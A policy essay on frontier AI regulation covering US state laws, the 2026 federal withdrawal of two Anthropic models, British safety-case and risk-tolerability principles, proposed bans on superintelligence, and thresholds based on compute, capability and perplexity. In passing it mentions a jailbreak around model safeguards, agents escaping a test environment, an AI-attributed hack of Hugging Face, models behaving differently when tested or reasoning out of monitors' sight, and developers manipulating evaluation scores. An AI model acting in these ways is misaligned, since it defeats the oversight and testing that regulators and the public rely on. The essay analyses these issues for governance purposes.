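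Shortly before California acted, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. California's decision to base the heavier duties on revenue reflects that argument. One advantage is that a company cannot escape its duties by not releasing a model. California's largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

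New York's RAISE Act is very similar. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster, another law firm, reports that the two laws require identical frameworks and reports on new models, and define catastrophic risk in the same way. They differ mainly in how they deal with incidents and penalties:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
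| Time allowed to report a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

The New York deadline comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the penalties come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. In Britain, an individual convicted of a serious COMAH offence can go to prison.

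California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. This resembles the offshore rule that makes it a crime to depart from an accepted safety case, except that nobody has to accept the framework first. The developer can also change any commitment in the framework without approval, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Neither law has yet produced much evidence on whether disclosure works. New York's is not in force, so it has produced no reports. In California, incident reports go to the state, not the public, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Outsiders can read the companies' frameworks and reports on new models but cannot compare them with a public record of incidents. Even when the reports become available, California's law will not let officials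 stop a model because of an alarming report, though the federal government stopped one by other means in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The Trump administration had at first wanted a voluntary system. In May, it planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity at a ceremony, but *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order did not survive "a few last-minute calls". Trump signed a version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before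 releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order expressly did not authorise a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that gaps could remain if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

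The two sides disagreed about the facts, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the case illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context, because people who defend computer systems make such requests every day.

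The legal basis was also doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. It is also far from clear that answering a foreign user's question counts as exporting the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later confirmed no other agencies had reviewed the decision and said no such review was required.

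The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases, including future models. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement was hardly voluntary.

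It is impossible to tell from the public record whether politics influenced the decision. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court for months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But it lifted the order fairly quickly, and the Center for American Progress, a severe critic of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for future models but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) could still not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. A company that suspects unfair treatment therefore has no public standard to compare its treatment with.

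### Criteria, reasons and appeals

Officials controlled a model's release without a licensing law, and the refusal to pass one may have left them with cruder tools. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except one-off private orders. Anthropic protested the directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent and fair statutory process. A statute could set public criteria, require officials to give reasons, and let companies appeal, as British safety law largely does.

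The offshore regulations and HSE's principles for assessing safety cases are public, so an operator can see how assessors will judge its case. The American test is classified, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers have limited ability to challenge the label "covered frontier model". Some secrecy is reasonable, since a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. A British AI regulator could publish the standard and keep the questions secret. But HSE's principles leave a lot to judgement, and if experts don't agree on what makes a model safe, publishing a vague standard will not constrain officials much.

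An inspector who serves a prohibition notice must specify what creates the risk of serious injury. A letter citing national security without details would not meet that requirement.

**Appeals.** In 2013 inspectors served a prohibition notice on Chevron because they thought corrosion had made walkways to the helideck of one of its North Sea platforms unsafe. Chevron later had the metal tested and found it was strong enough. An employment tribunal cancelled the notice, and in 2018 the Supreme Court confirmed that tribunals may consider evidence that emerges after the inspection. Anthropic wanted a similar chance to show that a danger the government believed in did not exist. But an appeal that takes nearly five years to reach the highest court is little help against an order that lasts 18 days. An AI tribunal would need expert members and would have to sit within days.

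Ministers also cannot tell HSE how to enforce the 1974 Act in a particular case, so a British defence secretary could not order it to serve a prohibition notice. AISI has no such protection, because it is part of a government department. If Parliament gave AISI the power to block models without first making it independent, a minister could privately pressure its staff.

Opponents of licensing still have a fair point about informal pressure. A company that needs official approval for every important release has more reason to agree to informal requests than a company that only has to publish reports, and it cannot appeal against a request it has agreed to. A deadline for decisions would help, because officials could not punish a company by leaving its application undecided.

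Protecting companies from officials also conflicts with making them prove their models are safe. A proposal in War on the Rocks for a narrow emergency power over AI models would place the burden of proof on the government throughout, with strict time limits and court review. That makes sense for an emergency order against a model already in use. Placing the burden on the government before release, however, would give up the main attraction of the offshore regime, which is that doubt counts against the operator.

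## The case that permission is not enough

Some critics of licensing fear that officials would use it to block harmless models, while others fear that officials would approve dangerous ones. The second group thinks nobody could now write an honest safety case for the most powerful systems that companies hope to build, so the law should stop companies from building them. They also think that inviting applications would mainly make building these systems look respectable.

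Senator Bernie Sanders wants the US Congress to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. He argued in September 2026 that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Some of the companies' staff agree. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games." A Google DeepMind engineer, Swante Scholz, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path. Both were endorsing Sanders's bill, so their statements don't show how many of their colleagues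 agree.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that developers grow AI systems without understanding how they work inside, and that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, the developer would have very little to put in a safety case. It could not argue that the model was too weak to do harm, so it would have to show that its safeguards could contain a system more capable than the people who designed them, or that the model would never try to get past them. Much weaker agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026.

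### Ban, pause and self-improvement

The people who want to stop some AI development don't all want to stop the same thing.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Building or using systems beyond human ability in most tasks | Never, or once there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Pause | Work on the most advanced models | When a regulator and its rules are ready |
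| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Using AI to design and build better AI | When people have better control of the technology |

The best-known call for a pause, an open letter in 2023, asked for six months, but the companies did not stop. A later statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had scientific consensus and public support. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both. It summarises another Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop new construction until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. That would limit the computing power for future models without requiring anyone to judge which models were dangerous.

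In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a scientist who often criticises the AI industry, rejects a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. But he writes that a pause of several years may be necessary, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He also wants a government agency for AI. The case for a pause depends on what researchers could learn during it. A pause gives them time if they can make progress with existing models, but if they need more capable models to study the dangers, it delays them too.

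The narrowest proposal concerns AI that builds better AI. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsors the ban with Sanders, suggested in November 2026 that a "skinny bill" on this alone could win some Republican support, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If better models keep speeding up work on their successors, a regulator will have less and less time to examine each one.

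A ban on self-improvement would cover work inside a company, which a rule on release would miss. But the ban would need a clear boundary. A model helps to build better AI both when it fixes a bug in the code for training its successor and when it designs and runs the whole experiment, but few people would want to send a programmer to prison over the bug fix.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

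Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, said "match or exceed" human performance. That wording would also have banned systems only as good as people, which is roughly what several companies say they are trying to build.

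The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, one of which Reason quotes as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any of these traits, including inside a company.

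The sponsors themselves said in their press release that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, both of which are on the list. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the frontier models that companies are already developing. That seems right, and it makes the precursor rule much stronger than the pause, because a model with a listed trait would remain illegal after the pause ended.

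The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. There is no deadline for this, so a government could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. This is close to the offshore sequence of a design notification followed by an accepted safety case. The sponsors therefore also want a permissioning regime for any advanced systems that the ban leaves legal.

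Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, compared with a maximum of two under COMAH. MeriTalk describes a "corporate death penalty", under which the government could force a company to dissolve. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. British employers can break the 1974 Act without being reckless, but they don't risk 20 years in prison. The vagueness of "could lead to" matters a great deal when sentences are that long.

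Reason also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. British major-hazard law also acts before harm occurs, to prevent another disaster like the Flixborough explosion. But it separates a hazard, which is the potential to cause harm, from a risk, which is the chance that the harm will happen. A chlorine tank is hazardous however well its owner looks after it, but the owner may keep it if the risk is low enough. The bill would ban a model for having a dangerous trait, however good its safeguards were. Someone who thinks no safeguard could contain a superintelligence will see little difference, but it is much harder to argue that safeguards would fail for every model that can deceive people.

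Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, but the pause would start whether or not any were reached.

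### Risks that no benefit can justify

HSE's own principles allow for banning an activity. They go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. It did so for nuclear power in 1988, and HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to all the hazards it regulates. The approach sorts risks into three regions:

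| Region | One person's risk of death per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must stop, whatever its benefits, unless somebody can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the operator assesses the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it |
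| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, but the operator must still take reasonably practicable precautions |

"Tolerable" here means that society will live with the risk to secure some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. The limit is ten times stricter for the public, who have the risk imposed on them.

HSE admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in mining and quarrying, which included offshore oil and gas, was about 1 in 14,600, far below the limit for workers. HSE also said the figures were guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Industry has not always interpreted them that way, judging by the complaint of Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

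The risk to each individual can be low even when a single accident would kill many people. HSE therefore proposed a separate limit for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to a cluster of oil and gas installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

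Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years is an average of one death a century. At the same average, the limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people would be one in 100,000 a year. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for an AI model set a target of one in ten million for an accident of that size, which is a hundred times stricter. For the death of all eight billion people alive, the same method gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year, which no developer could demonstrate. HSE said its criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations, and this figure shows why nobody should apply it to human extinction.

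The limit for individuals is easier to apply. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years, each person's risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public. People who put the chance at 1% or higher can fairly say that British principles would rule the activity out whatever its benefits. But nobody can measure the chance, and people who think it is a thousand times smaller would put each person's risk at the boundary of the broadly acceptable region.

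HSE considers more than numbers. It believed that society regards some risks as unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because the consequences are too extreme. It also gave two reasons why an activity might be intolerable whatever the precautions. The danger may be so great and so hard to control that nobody could be confident of any safeguard, or the public, acting through democratic institutions, may refuse to accept the risk even though experts think the safeguards are adequate. These reasons closely match the two conditions in the call to prohibit superintelligence, which are scientific consensus and public support.

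The same document also offers support to opponents of a ban. It warns that fixed limits can lead officials to base decisions on worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality", which causes needless alarm and expense. It also says that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace, and Trump's talk of a race with China is an argument of that kind. The principles can justify banning superintelligence only to someone who already accepts that the danger is real and that no available safeguard would work.

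### Whether a regulator would refuse

Supporters of permission reply that a regime with the power to refuse is already a conditional ban. If nobody can write an honest safety case for a superintelligence, the regulator will refuse permission to use it. The law would not need to define superintelligence, or to be amended if researchers later found a way to make it safe.

This works for a rule copied from the offshore regime, if the rule applies before the dangerous stage, which may be training. It works less well for a rule copied from COMAH, because COMAH doesn't require the regulator to accept the operator's case.

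Permissioning also assumes that the regulator will recognise and reject a bad safety case. Suppose assessors correctly reject 95% of unsafe models. If they assess twenty such models and their mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that they will approve at least one. A chemical regulator can learn from a mistake like that, but people who fear that AI could cause human extinction do not expect AI regulators to have that opportunity.

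The other objection is that regulators seldom ban a whole industry. HSE gave this some support in 2001, when it described outright bans as relatively rare. Its examples were small. One was 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, so exposure was very hard to control. Another was the use of certain lead glazes in pottery. Manufacturers had alternatives to both, so the bans cost them fairly little. HSE said bans were rare because better technology could now control most risks, and because regulators could often calm public concern with progressively stricter rules, up to and including licensing. People who think a licence would make superintelligence look respectable could cite that second reason.

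The Canvey Island limit also came from a decision to let existing plants continue, though only after improvements. HSE is stricter about proposed developments. In 2001 it advised councils against most new housing near chemical plants if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public. It explained that refusing a new development costs relatively little compared with making an existing one safer. An AI regulator would probably also find it easier to refuse a proposed model than a finished one that had cost billions to train.

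The number of formal refusals is a poor guide to how strict a regulator is. The offshore regulator returns hopeless safety cases within about two weeks, and an operator that expects trouble can redesign its plant or withdraw. But even a strict regulator judges one installation at a time, so refusing a safety case stops a platform without stopping the oil industry.

Britain has stopped an entire activity by withholding permission at least once. In August 2019 fracking, which breaks up underground rock to release gas, caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake near Blackpool. The industry's regulator concluded that it could not accurately predict such tremors. That November the government stopped fracking in England by announcing a presumption against granting further consents. Supporters of a conditional ban have much the same approach in mind, since doubt counted against the operators. But ministers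 made the decision, and the industry had yet to sell any gas. The moratorium was also easy to reverse. Liz Truss's government lifted it in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak's restored it within weeks.

British nuclear law separates the decision about an activity from the decision about a site. Before anyone can use a new type of reactor, ministers must decide that its benefits outweigh any harm to health from radiation, a step called justification. The nuclear regulator then judges whether a particular company can run a particular site safely. Parliament could divide decisions about AI in a similar way, deciding for itself whether anyone may build superintelligence and leaving the regulator to judge safety cases for less capable models. The regulator would then never have to decide the whole industry's future, but somebody would still have to work out which models counted as superintelligent.

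## Can a threshold pick out the dangerous models?

A tiered regime has to sort sites or models before examining them, because the tier determines which ones are examined. COMAH sorts chemical sites mainly by how many tonnes of dangerous substances they hold. AI has no agreed equivalent. The main candidates are the computation used in training, measured capability, the developer's size and the number of users, and each would put a different set of models in the upper tier.

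Tonnage works because a site can't release more chlorine than it holds. The operator knows the figure before it builds, an inspector can check it against the size of the tanks, and the toxicity of a tonne of chlorine doesn't change from year to year. Tonnage doesn't measure how well the operator runs the plant, but the safety report covers that. None of the AI measures has all of these advantages.

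| Measure | What it captures | When a regulator could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic that went into making the model | Roughly, before training |
| Measured capability | What the model can do in tests | Mostly after training |
| Developer's size | Revenue, or spending on AI | Every year, from the accounts |
| Number of users | How many people or firms rely on the model | After release |

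### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. To predict one token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations each. This gives a simple estimate:

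training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a third of the 10²⁶ in California's law. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the figure would fall to 3 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds.

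A regulator can check the amount of training compute a developer declares against its hardware. Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed. Together they would do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations in about 87 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take only about 29 days, so a developer that declared that figure would have to account for the other 58 days of chip use.

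In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute was the best measure then available for deciding which models deserved a closer look. Compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They wanted it used only as a first filter, with other evidence determining what precautions a developer had to take. Sara Hooker was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 with 180 billion parameters, which much smaller models soon outperformed. Its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The following year, the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters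 and 15 trillion training tokens, beat it using about a fifth of the compute.

The evidence from late 2026 favours Hooker. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. They included models that had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have exceeded that figure. Even so, a threshold meant to identify frontier models works poorly if it misses several of them.

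California's law did not cover one of the first serious incidents, OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish said the hack was out of scope because the law relied solely on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has wanted the threshold for large developers lowered to 10²⁵. McCandlish expected this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

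Lowering the threshold tenfold would help for about two years if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. It would also cover more companies. If each chip cost $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations on the chips above would cost about $140 million, and a run of 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million, which quite a few start-ups can raise.

### Abilities that add little to the count

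The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning done afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capability grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the industry's turn to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

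A rule can also count the compute used in reinforcement learning, but a small amount can have a large effect. Suppose the model with 500 billion parameters attempts 100,000 problems 64 times each and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to write and six to learn from. The total is about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. Real runs may be much larger, but the count doesn't show whether the compute was used to teach a model to write poetry or to break into computers.

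A training count also leaves out the compute used to run the model. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁵ operations to write 1,000 tokens and 10¹⁸ to reason for a million. The longer reasoning may produce a far better answer, but the training count is the same. A user with enough money can also run hundreds of copies together, as happened in one of the incidents of summer 2026. COMAH handles a similar problem by setting a much lower threshold for hot ethanol than for cold, but a site's operator controls how its ethanol is kept. An AI developer can limit how much compute its customers use if it sells access to the model, but not if it publishes the weights.

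**Distillation.** A small model can acquire much of a large one's ability by training on its answers. Suppose the model with 500 billion parameters, the teacher, generates a trillion tokens of worked solutions, which takes about 10²⁴ operations. A student with 50 billion parameters then trains on 5 trillion tokens, including those solutions, which takes another 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the EU's threshold and a twelfth of the compute used to train the teacher. The student will usually be weaker than the teacher but may still be dangerous, and a different company can train it.

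A rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's. That would catch this model, but it would also catch thousands of harmless ones, because developers now routinely train small models on the output of large ones.

### The EU's two levels

The European Union has the most developed law that uses a compute threshold. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 imposes duties on every developer that sells or gives away a general-purpose model in the EU, and stricter duties if the model poses "systemic risk". Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

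| Duty on the developer | General-purpose model | With systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Have a policy on copyright | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including by simulated attack | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
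| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft | No | Yes |

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the upper level, based on factors including its abilities, training data and reach, and can change the threshold without a new Act. The Act counts the operations spent on generating synthetic data and on fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving work to a later stage.

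A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires developers to consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, decide in advance which tiers are acceptable, and report their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The EU therefore uses compute much as Heim and Koessler proposed, to decide which developers must assess their models, and has those developers judge the risk by what the models can do.

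The duties began in August 2025, but the Act lets the Commission enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

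As with COMAH, the developer doesn't have to wait for anyone to accept its case. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still inside the company, since it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. After the Hugging Face hack, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Europe's rules might not cover the model that OpenAI blamed. In October, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Moving the compute threshold would not settle whether the Act covers internal models, because that depends on when the duties start.

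### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold measures the hazard more directly, and some developers' safety frameworks already contain such thresholds. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading companies, includes a testing method in which novices carry out a simulated part of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success.

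The results of such trials are less precise than a tonnage. Suppose 5 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 100 succeed with it. The model appears to have raised the success rate by 7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 15 points. This is consistent with both a harmless model and one that quadruples a novice's chances. Larger groups would narrow the range, but the developer may have a better model before a trial with 1,000 people ends.

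Failing a hard test is useful evidence that a model lacks an ability, so developers have relied on such tests to show that their models are safe. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that hard enough tests are becoming scarce, and suggests replacing them with unsolved research problems. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them.

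Tests can also be manipulated. A developer that wants a low score can ask questions badly or withhold the tools that a determined criminal would use. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If inspectors ran the tests themselves, developers would have less scope to manipulate them, but the model could still behave differently.

Combining many tests can reduce the weakness of relying on a single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which explains the method, the index can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. That makes it practical for a regulator comparing several developers. But an index of general ability could give a middling score to a specialised model that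 was excellent at designing viruses, so the law would still need separate thresholds for particular dangers. Under COMAH, different poisons can be added together as fractions of their thresholds, but nobody has worked out a comparable way to add skill at hacking to knowledge of viruses.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using perplexity, which developers can measure before testing any particular ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

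According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These values are equivalent to guessing between about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 tokens respectively. OpenAI tested the models on its own internal source code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He wanted developers to agree limits and not cross them until they had made specific progress in understanding and monitoring AI.

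OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before moving past each threshold, which is close to a series of hold points at a nuclear site. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they named no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty for a developer that exceeded the limit.

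Perplexity has some of the advantages of tonnage. It is a single number, it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, and a developer can watch it fall during training and stop before it crosses the threshold. It could also give some warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which a list of capability thresholds cannot do.

Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), saying that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The scores that 机器之心 took from his charts show how much this matters. The last column gives Anthropic's version of the capability index.

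| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The measure tracks capability better over a longer period, since the model with by far the lowest perplexity in the table is also the most capable.

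Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests, which an auditor is more likely to catch. This is a serious problem for a legal limit based on loss, because companies would have an incentive to manipulate the figure once it determined what they could build.

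His third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's audits, its larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treated this as preliminary. Fable was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being tested. OpenAI has contrary evidence that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning where monitors can't see it.

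Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of secret texts. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that training data and methods also affect the scores, so correcting for tokens would not make them fully comparable.

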